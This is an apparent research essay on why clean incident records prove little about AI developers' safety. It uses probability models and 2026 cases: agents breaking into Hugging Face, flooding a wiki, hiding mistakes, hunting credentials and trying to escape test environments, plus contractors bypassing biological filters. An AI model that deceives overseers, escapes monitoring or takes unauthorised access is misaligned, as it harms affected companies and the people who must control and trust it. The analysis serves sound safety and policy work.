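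That record may have been a real achievement. Crews have many opportunities every day to fall or crush a hand, so a long period without such injuries is reasonable evidence that they work carefully. But it is very weak evidence about the risk of a blowout. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that large accidents can have many causes, most of them unrelated to what workplace-injury programmes address. Hallowell and colleagues found something similar in construction, where companies' injury rates were not associated with deaths.

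There had been more relevant warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that in December 2009 oil and gas came up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. The emergency device for sealing the well worked, but Transocean did not fully share its findings with workers elsewhere. On 8 March 2010, oil and gas flowed up the Deepwater Horizon's own well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed, and BP did nothing about the slow response. Federal regulators had given both companies awards for their safety programmes over the years.

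An AI company that advertises a low rate of offensive or inaccurate answers may have earned that record through careful work, but the record is weak evidence about whether somebody could use its models to make a weapon.

### Near misses that people count as successes

At NASA and on the Deepwater Horizon, people had seen a dangerous event end without disaster and carried on. Experiments suggest this reaction is common. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, but people rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and the manager who failed quite differently.

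In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt less at risk and was more likely to choose the dangerous option.

Feeling somewhat safer can be reasonable when the risk is unknown. Suppose someone thinks a hazard's chance of causing disaster each time is equally likely to be 10% or 30% (invented figures), and then sees it pass harmlessly three times. Their estimate of the risk should fall from 20% to about 16%. But if long experience has established that the risk is 20%, three lucky escapes are no reason to change the estimate. And when the hazard comes as a surprise, as the eroded rings did, the estimate should rise.

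The description of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. A company that describes an AI agent's escape from a test environment as "contained, with no harm done" may encourage the same mistake, instead of using the escape as data on how often its safeguards fail.

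### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's biological filters were missing for eleven months from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and nothing bad seems to have happened. The filters are classifiers, programs that stop a model's reply when a conversation appears to concern biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the gap began in May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards.

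The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have kept out even the lower tier of attackers it plans for. The cause was a flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

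Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

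The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have asked for dangerous material without standing out. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts that the model marked came from such an attacker, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, they had a 92% chance of missing it.

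Even if no contractor misused the models, the number of exchanges makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Its strength depends on how many people with access wanted to make a weapon, and there may well have been none. In that case the outcome would have been clean with or without the filters, so we learn almost nothing about how much protection they give.

If none of 50,000 people misused the models, and the review would have caught anyone who did, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 17,000 on the share of misusers. That is mildly reassuring about the contractors. But if 50 million members of the public (an invented figure) had the same unfiltered access and were no more inclined to misuse it, the same bound would allow up to 3,000 misusers.

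The gap is also evidence about Anthropic's practices. Suppose a developer with thorough checks has a 10% chance of leaving such a gap open for eleven months, and one with poor checks has a 50% chance (invented figures). Finding the gap then favours poor checks by five to one. The clean outcome does little to offset this, because harm was unlikely in either case. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Although its review had found no harm, Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it published at the time, according to The Next Web.

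A second failure on the same platforms supports that decision. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models that were not part of their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking filters. Anthropic says that nobody took the models themselves or reached customer data. But at least a few of the contractors were willing to break the rules, which makes it harder to attribute the clean outcome to their good intentions as a group.

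Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right concern, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. But Mowshowitz was slightly more reassured after reading Anthropic's report, provided that the company is not leaving out the worst mistakes, having expected mistakes at least as bad as these and not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

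## Incidents that go undetected or unreported

Anthropic could search its contractors' past chats for harm that nobody had noticed at the time. Outsiders can rarely do that. They see only the incidents that somebody detects and discloses, so the record they judge depends on how visible a developer's incidents are, as well as on how safe the developer is.

### How low visibility improves a record

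Suppose a developer has λ serious incidents a year, and each has an independent probability $v$ of becoming public. Known incidents then occur at a rate of $\lambda v$, and the chance of a clean record over $T$ years is

$$P(\text{clean record})=e^{-\lambda vT}.$$

The table applies this to two invented developers over two years.

| | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents per year | 2 | 0.5 |
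| Visibility | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents expected in two years | 4 | 1 |
| Known incidents expected in two years | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a clean record | 67% | 41% |
| Hidden incidents expected, given a clean record | 3.6 | 0.1 |

Dogwood has four times as many incidents as Elm, but it is more likely to have a clean record. An observer who initially thought a record equally likely to belong to either developer should, on seeing that it is clean, put the chance that it is Dogwood's at 62%. In this model, hidden incidents occur independently of known ones, so Dogwood's clean record is no reason to expect fewer hidden incidents. Given a clean record, the chance that Dogwood had no incidents is only 3%, compared with 90% for Elm.

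A longer record usually helps to separate skill from luck, but here it makes the error worse. A clean record favours Dogwood over Elm by 1.6 to one over two years and by 12 to one over ten.

The rule of three also needs correcting, because it bounds the rate of known incidents, $\lambda v$, rather than the true rate, λ. After four years without a known incident, the upper bound on known incidents is 0.75 a year. With 10% visibility, the bound on true incidents is ten times that, 7.5 a year. No amount of incident data can separate λ from $v$ without other evidence about one of them.

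If we have other evidence about a developer's true incident rate, λ, a clean record can even suggest that its monitoring is poor. Suppose an observer is sure that a developer averages one serious incident a year, and thinks its visibility (the share of incidents that become known) is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. These figures are invented. After two years with no known incidents, the observer should be 83% confident that visibility is only 10%.

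A company that detects half its incidents and discloses a fifth of those has 10% visibility, the same as Dogwood. Halving visibility improves a developer's public record as much as halving its incidents, and is probably much cheaper.

### Ten weeks from first activity to disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the break-in to 11 July.

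| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First unauthorised activity by the agents |
| Late May | One team at OpenAI sees signs of such activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents |
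| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link |

On 15 July, nine weeks after this began, OpenAI's public record contained nothing about it. For the next few days, the public knew about the break-in but not which developer's models were responsible.

The late-May sighting shows that detection can be partial. Somebody at OpenAI noticed part of what was happening about eight weeks before the company made the link, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. The early activity was not yet a serious incident, and warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

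Delays like this shorten the period for which a clean record is evidence. If incidents typically take ten weeks to become public, the last ten weeks of a record provide almost no information, so a clean year provides about 42 weeks of evidence.

Some of OpenAI's delays were much longer. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that on 16 September the company disclosed six more cases, the oldest from October 2025. Models had hidden their mistakes, looked for credentials nobody had given them, uploaded files to the public internet, and exchanged messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. Nothing in the descriptions suggests severe harm, so a count of serious incidents would exclude these cases. But if eleven months were a typical delay, a year with no reported incidents would provide only one month of evidence.

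OpenAI announced a faster reporting procedure on the same day. It says it will report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a third party, so these deadlines may not apply to the incidents that matter most.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

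Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these episodes were not yet public, and Mills' sources expected the total to grow.

This does not mean there were tens of thousands of serious incidents. The episodes include failed attempts, and they come from both internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

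Companies also run so many tests that even rare misbehaviour can add up to a large total. In one kind of test, Anthropic had made the task impossible to complete without escaping the test environment, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a hypothetical million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A developer could therefore have thousands of these episodes and still truthfully report no serious incidents. But the episodes do show that the public was seeing a very small share of the models' misbehaviour, and nobody outside the companies could check how they had sorted the minor cases from the serious ones.

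### What each developer has disclosed

| Developer | Incidents that became public in 2026 | How they became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face, posts on a German wiki, and six milder cases | Hugging Face, outside researchers and OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic | Unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic's own searches and the UK AI Security Institute |
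| Google DeepMind | Access to three companies' systems during a test | The Wall Street Journal, after which Google confirmed it |
| Meta | Hacking of real systems during tests before release | Meta's own statement |
| xAI | No comparable disclosure in coverage of the other four | Not applicable |

In the wiki incident, detection did not lead to disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks." The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept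 a history of edits. If the agents had written to a private server, outsiders would probably have found nothing.

Anthropic announced its first three cases on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found them, so Anthropic's detection of its own incidents depended partly on another company's openness. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews, say, 5% of its transcripts and an incident appears in only one of them, the review has at most a 5% chance of finding it.

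Anthropic has since added a program that watches for escape attempts during its internal cybersecurity tests, blocks them and alerts a human. If the program works, Anthropic will detect more attempts than before, so a higher count next year could reflect better monitoring rather than worse models.

In Google's case, both detection and disclosure were delayed. The incidents happened in May, in a test run by an outside firm called Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular notified the relevant developers, including Google, about two months later, in late July. The public found out about seven weeks after that, when Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

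According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google explained that it did not consider this an example of misalignment. The model had mistaken real websites for part of the exercise, and Google says the model stopped each time it realised the mistake. That may be a fair description of the model's behaviour, but Google's record would then show no incidents from this test if it counted misaligned actions, and three if it counted unauthorised access.

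The cases from Irregular's tests are also a poor basis for comparing developers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in them, and Irregular says Google's incidents involved the same security problems as the others. A developer that hired a different tester would have avoided these incidents without being any more careful.

For xAI, the developer of the Grok models, the public evidence is an allegation rather than an incident (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). If the allegation is true, employees have a reason to keep quiet about problems, which would make incidents less visible. If it is false, the lack of disclosures could still mean either that xAI had no such incidents or that nobody looked for them. An evaluator who ranked the five companies by fewest known incidents would put xAI first on almost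 no evidence.

METR's list of agent incidents shows how much disclosure can affect a comparison of developers. Of its 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic published many detailed cases and OpenAI published few. Yet the test that compared eight developers would firmly reject luck, because if each case were equally likely to come from either company, Anthropic would have 21 or more of them about 0.014% of the time. The list also includes two cases from companies that asked for anonymity, so they can't be added to any developer's count.

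### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce these differences, but only for incidents above the legal threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specifically for general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

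California's law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. An analysis by the California Legislature adds that they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
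- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

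Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet this threshold. The definition suggests why. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the rule about deception could have applied. That rule requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that the agents' behaviour showed this, but the wording leaves plenty of room to disagree.

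Starting on 1 January 2027, the state must report to its legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Because of the threshold, the first report could contain no incidents at all, even though OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world. The law also provides for anonymised, aggregated figures, so even a complete report would not help anyone compare developers.

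The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, Article 73 generally gives companies up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, and less time for the gravest. Another article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

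*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the EU about the break-in. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. According to GovAI, the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had broken into, and government testers.

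GovAI makes seven proposals. Two would extend the law to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Two more would improve detection by making it easier to trace an agent to its operator and by specifying what data developers must keep. A fifth would encourage disclosure through pilot schemes that give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The last two would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and plans to fix the failures and share the lessons.

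Legal protection may be necessary because punishment discourages reporting. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them. In American aviation, the regulator has NASA run a voluntary reporting system. People are more willing to report to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Anonymous reports help an industry learn, but the public cannot use them to judge which company is safer.

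Support for broader reporting has grown since the break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that included expanded incident reporting and independent safety testing.

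If reporting improves, a developer's record may look worse even though the developer has become safer. Suppose Dogwood halves its true rate from two incidents a year to one, while a new law raises the share of its incidents that become known from 10% to 50%. Its known incidents would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 a year. A customer who looked only at the count would conclude that Dogwood had become two and a half times as dangerous.

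### More reports and better safety

Researchers in other fields have checked whether organisations that report more incidents are safer. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals*, studied the incident reports that all of England's acute hospitals sent to a national system. Reporting rates rose steadily over the 18 months after hospitals joined, probably more because staff were getting used to the system than because care was getting worse.

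Staff at hospitals that reported more incidents tended to view safety culture and incident reporting more favourably, and these hospitals tended to have better ratings for risk management. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests they also recorded problems that are easier to overlook. But Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent association between reporting rates and death rates, after adjusting for the deaths expected from each hospital's mix of patients.

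So a high reporting rate was evidence of a good reporting culture, but not clearly of safer care. Part of the link with culture is almost circular, because the staff survey asked about incident reporting. The lack of a link with deaths is also weak evidence, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with safety incidents, so a real difference in safety could easily go unnoticed. The study doesn't support treating a hospital with few reports as safe.

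*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) had a better measure of unreported injuries. It studied 38 companies working on a large construction site in the northwestern United States. Federal rules required the companies to log injuries, and the site's shared insurance programme allowed the researchers to compare those logs with medical claims.

The companies had logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers in a year, but the claims showed another 10.90 that they should have logged, so visibility was about 22%. It depended on *safety climate*, which the researchers measured by surveying 1,390 workers. Companies with a good safety climate failed to log 47% of eligible injuries, compared with 81% at companies with a poor one.

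With those figures, a company with a poor climate could have about 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still log the same number. A client choosing between them by their logs might see three injuries per 100 workers at each, when the true rates were about 15.8 at the company with the poor climate and 5.7 at the other.

This was one site in one year, and even the medical claims would miss injuries that nobody treated. AI developers may also behave differently, because a break-in at another company is harder to hide than a sprained wrist. But the same pattern is plausible among them, because a company that takes safety seriously will probably both prevent more incidents and look harder for the rest. Companies with more incidents will then tend to detect a smaller share of them. Where that happens, counts of known incidents make careless developers look better than they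 are.

A long list of incidents is not a good sign in itself, because the developer may simply have many incidents. Who found the incidents and how severe they were are more informative than the length of the list. A developer's visibility is probably high if it finds most of its own incidents and reports many minor ones for every severe one, and probably low if most of its known incidents came to light through victims, journalists or outside researchers.

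### Estimating the incidents nobody has seen

*Capture-recapture* quantifies that last idea. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of a later catch has tags, they infer that the first catch was about a fifth of all the fish.

For incidents, two independent searches replace the two catches. Let one search find $n_1$ incidents and the other $n_2$, with $m$ in common. If the searches are independent, the first should find the same share of the second's incidents as it finds of all $N$ incidents:

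$$\frac{m}{n_2}\approx\frac{n_1}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose a developer's monitors find 30 minor incidents in a year. Outside investigators search the same logs and find 20, including 12 that the monitors had found. The monitors caught 12 of those 20, so they seem to detect 60% of incidents. If their 30 incidents are 60% of the total, the estimated total is 50. The two searches together found 38 different incidents, which leaves about 12 that neither found. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from the 38 already found to about 61.

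The estimate is too low when some incidents are easier for both searches to find than others. Suppose 100 incidents occurred. Each search has a 70% chance of finding each of the 40 that affected other companies, and a 10% chance of finding each of the 60 that stayed inside the developer's systems (invented figures again). Each search finds 34 on average, and about 20 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 57. It misses nearly half the incidents because the large overlap among the conspicuous ones makes both searches look thorough. If neither search could detect a certain kind of incident, such as one in which a model successfully hid what it had done, adding 1,000 of them would not change the estimate.

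The estimate is also too low if one search guides the other. In September, outside researchers published a reconstruction of the agents' activity around Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it was already investigating activity consistent with their findings. That agreement is poor evidence that OpenAI had found nearly everything, because the researchers knew where to look. The estimate is too high if investigators deliberately skip incidents that are already public. If the 20 incidents in the first example had included only four that the monitors found, the formula would have given 150.

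The searches must also use the same definition of an incident, and analysts must be able to tell when two reports describe the same event. If the developer listed a break-in as one incident and investigators listed it as five, the comparison would be unreliable. The developer also has to show its list to somebody, because an analyst who compares the public lists will count any incident the developer detected but kept secret as one it missed.

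A third search lets the analyst check whether some pairs of searches overlap more than they would if they were independent, and adjust for it. But there are still incidents that all three missed, and the analyst has to assume that the pattern among the incidents the searches found also applies to those.

The method usually has too few serious incidents to work with. If two searches each find one incident and it is the same one, the estimated total is one. If they find different incidents, the formula divides by zero. If both find nothing, as with a clean record, the method gives no estimate. An analyst could instead estimate the visibility of minor incidents and apply it to serious ones, but serious incidents may be more or less visible. A hospital will notice if its network goes down, but a model that is trying to avoid detection may cause serious harm before anybody notices.

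A company can measure detection more directly by planting harmless fake incidents in its logs and counting how many its staff find. If they find 14 of 20, they detect about 70% of incidents like those. If they find all 20, they could still be missing up to about 15%, by the rule of three. The fakes need to be as hard to spot as real incidents, which is difficult to achieve for kinds of incident nobody has seen before. The exercise also doesn't measure whether the company would report a real incident once it found one.

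## Why a record loses value as AI systems change

Even if a developer found and disclosed every past incident, its record would describe models it has since replaced. The constant-rate formulas give an incident-free 2023 the same weight as the most recent incident-free year, although the models of 2023 could do much less harm.

### Discounting old exposure

Imagine a developer that keeps its safety practice fixed while its models become more dangerous, so that its incident rate grows by the same proportion every year. If the rate today is λ and the growth rate is $g$, the rate $s$ years ago was $\lambda e^{-gs}$. The chance of a clean record depends only on the total expected number of incidents, which we get by adding up these rates over the $T$ years of the record:

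$$m=\int_0^T \lambda e^{-gs}\,ds=\lambda\,\frac{1-e^{-gT}}{g}.$$

At a constant rate, the total would be $\lambda T$. The fraction has taken the place of $T$, so it tells us how many years at today's rate the record is worth. If the rate doubles every year, $g$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and four clean years count as

$$\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{0.693}\approx 1.35\text{ years}.$$

The latest year contributes 0.72 years of this, and the three before it contribute 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09. Older years would add almost nothing, because a record of any length counts for at most $1/g$, which here is 1.44 years. The table applies the formula to invented growth rates.

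| Yearly growth in the incident rate | What four clean years count as | Most that any clean record can count as | 95% upper bound on today's yearly rate after four clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | No limit | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 |
| Doubles | 1.35 years | 1.44 years | 2.2 |
| Quadruples | 0.72 years | 0.72 years | 4.2 |
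| Grows tenfold | 0.43 years | 0.43 years | 6.9 |

If incident rates were constant, we could wait for better evidence. It took 33 clean years to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 between the careful developer, with 0.01 incidents a year, and the careless one, with 0.1. If those are instead their rates today, and both rates have doubled every year, four clean years give a ratio of 1.13, and even a much longer clean record could not raise it above 1.14.

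A rising incident rate weakens forecasts more than estimates of today's yearly rate, λ. If the rate keeps doubling every year, a developer should expect 1.44λ incidents over the coming year, more than the 1.35λ expected over the previous four years together. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the rate, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would give a developer with four clean years an 80% chance of a clean fifth year if the rate were constant. With yearly doubling, the chance is 1.35/(1.35 + 1.44), or 48%.

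The discount is smaller if use has grown too, because most of the exposure is then recent. Suppose that use and the danger of each use have both doubled every year. Four years of use then equal 1.35 years at the current rate, and discounting the earlier, less dangerous use reduces this to 0.72. The discount removes just under half of the developer's exposure, compared with two-thirds if use had been steady.

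If a developer's safeguards improved as fast as its models became more dangerous, its incident rate stayed flat and all four years of its record should count in full. But the developer would need evidence of that improvement from outside the record, because counting the years in full assumes the improvement that the record is supposed to demonstrate.

### How fast the models are changing

Nobody has measured $g$ for serious AI incidents, but there are good measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about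 an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

A model's time horizon does not measure its hazard, because the incident rate also depends on what the model has access to, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. A more capable model may also misunderstand its instructions less often. If the incident rate rose in proportion to the time horizon, the last row of the table would apply, and four years without an incident would count as about five months. If it rose with the cube root of the time horizon, it would roughly double each year. We don't know whether either assumption is close to the truth, but the older part of any developer's record comes from much weaker models.

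It can be hard to say how capable even the latest model is. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR thought the results were consistent with capabilities advancing roughly on trend, and that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

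Some capabilities also arrive suddenly. According to SiliconANGLE, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities. For harms that require such an ability, exposure from before a developer's models had it should not count. If the models gained it eight months ago, the developer's record for that kind of harm is eight months long, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.5 incidents a year.

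The danger can grow even if the models behave better. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview, describes the model as both Anthropic's best-aligned so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Its methods tend to be harder for people to follow, and people have reason to supervise it less because it gets more done on its own. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its earlier models, and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

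### When engineers accept a service record

Reliability engineers have long had to decide whether a component's past service counts in a new system. IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, allows some components to qualify as *proven in use*. The component must have a clearly restricted function, and its record must come from the same configuration, used under the same or similar conditions as in the new system.

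An annex to the standard gives guidance on how long a record software needs, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce. It amounts to the rule of three. For 95% confidence, a system that acts only when called on needs 300 demands without a failure to qualify for the lowest of four safety levels, and 300,000 for the highest. A system that runs continuously needs between three million and three billion hours. Daniels and Tudor list the conditions under which such a record is valid:

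- Nobody has changed the software during the period, unless somebody can show why the change does not matter.
- The claim covers only the version that built up the record, running on the same hardware.
- The software will face the same mix of situations as before.
- The record contains no failures, and any failure restarts the count.
- The operators had an effective way to notice and record faults.

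Fixing a fault does not restore the record. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in the same time and had every fault repaired. Neither now has a known defect, but we should expect more failures from the program that needed repairs.

They doubt that statistical claims about software are sound even under these conditions. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failing for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its guidance software, carried over from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. Supporters of the statistical approach reply that a program's inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures are random in practice even though the program is not. That seems right for many programs, but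 it doesn't help when the new conditions differ from the old ones in a way nobody has considered.

Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each tells us little about how one copy will behave over days or months. Similarly, a billion short chats are weak evidence about an agent that works for 27 hours, during which it can accumulate errors or run into a restriction that would not come up in a short task.

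An AI developer could rarely satisfy these conditions. Users keep finding new tasks for a model, and each new model would restart the count. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and Mythos 5 about two months later. Two months without a serious incident would leave an upper bound of 18 serious incidents a year. The conditions guard against false confidence by discarding nearly all the evidence from earlier models, including evidence of how good the developer is at making models.

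### Earlier products of the same process

A model from the Centre for Software Reliability in London uses some of that information. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, treat software development as a random draw from all the programs that a given process might produce for a given problem. A proportion θ of these programs are *perfect*, meaning they would never fail however long they ran. A clean run by one program is evidence about that program, and clean runs by several are also evidence about θ and therefore about the next program from the same process.

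Claiming that a system is perfect has an advantage over claiming that it rarely fails. To be 99% confident that a system will get through 100 demands without failing, we need a failure rate of about one in 10,000. For 10,000 demands, we need one in a million. But if we are 99% confident that the system is perfect, we can be just as confident that it will get through any number of demands. For an AI model, the equivalent claim would be that it has no dangerous goals at all, rather than that it rarely acts on them.

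The observer never learns for certain that an earlier program was perfect, since a flawed program can also have a clean run. Let $R$ be the probability that a program drawn from the process is flawed but gets through its run anyway. If the programs are independent draws, the chance that $k$ of them all have clean records is

$$(\theta+R)^k.$$

The evidence is strong only if $R$ is small. Suppose a good process produces sound models, meaning ones with no dangerous goals, 95% of the time, and a poor process does so 50% of the time. Before seeing any record, an observer who thinks a developer equally likely to have either process gives the next model a 72.5% chance of being sound. The table shows what the observer should think after four models with clean records. All figures are invented.

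| | Unsound models reveal themselves 80% of the time | Unsound models reveal themselves 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a good process | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance that the process is good | 87% | 55% |
| Chance that the next model is sound | 89% | 75% |

Four incident-free predecessors are good evidence that a new model is sound if an unsound model would usually have been detected, and weak evidence otherwise. An unsound model might go undetected because monitoring is poor, because it is careful, or because it is too weak to do anything noticeable.

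Like Bishop and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues work from limited statements of prior belief, but their method still requires that the earlier products came from the same process and solved a similar problem. AI developers change their training methods, data and scale between models, so whether two models come from the same process is a matter of judgement.

### Anthropic's argument from its earlier models

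Anthropic makes this kind of argument in Claim 3.1 of its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It states that experience with its earlier models suggests that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely" in Mythos 5 and Model 2, the models the report covers. Model 2 is slightly more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it only internally. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, whereas *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular circumstances.

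The three premises are much the same as in the February report, and they match the terms used by Zhao and colleagues, shown here in parentheses. Anthropic trained the models in similar ways (the same process), it would probably have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment in an earlier model ($R$ is small), and it noticed none (every earlier product has a clean record).

The premise that Anthropic would have noticed depends on another claim in the report, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it.

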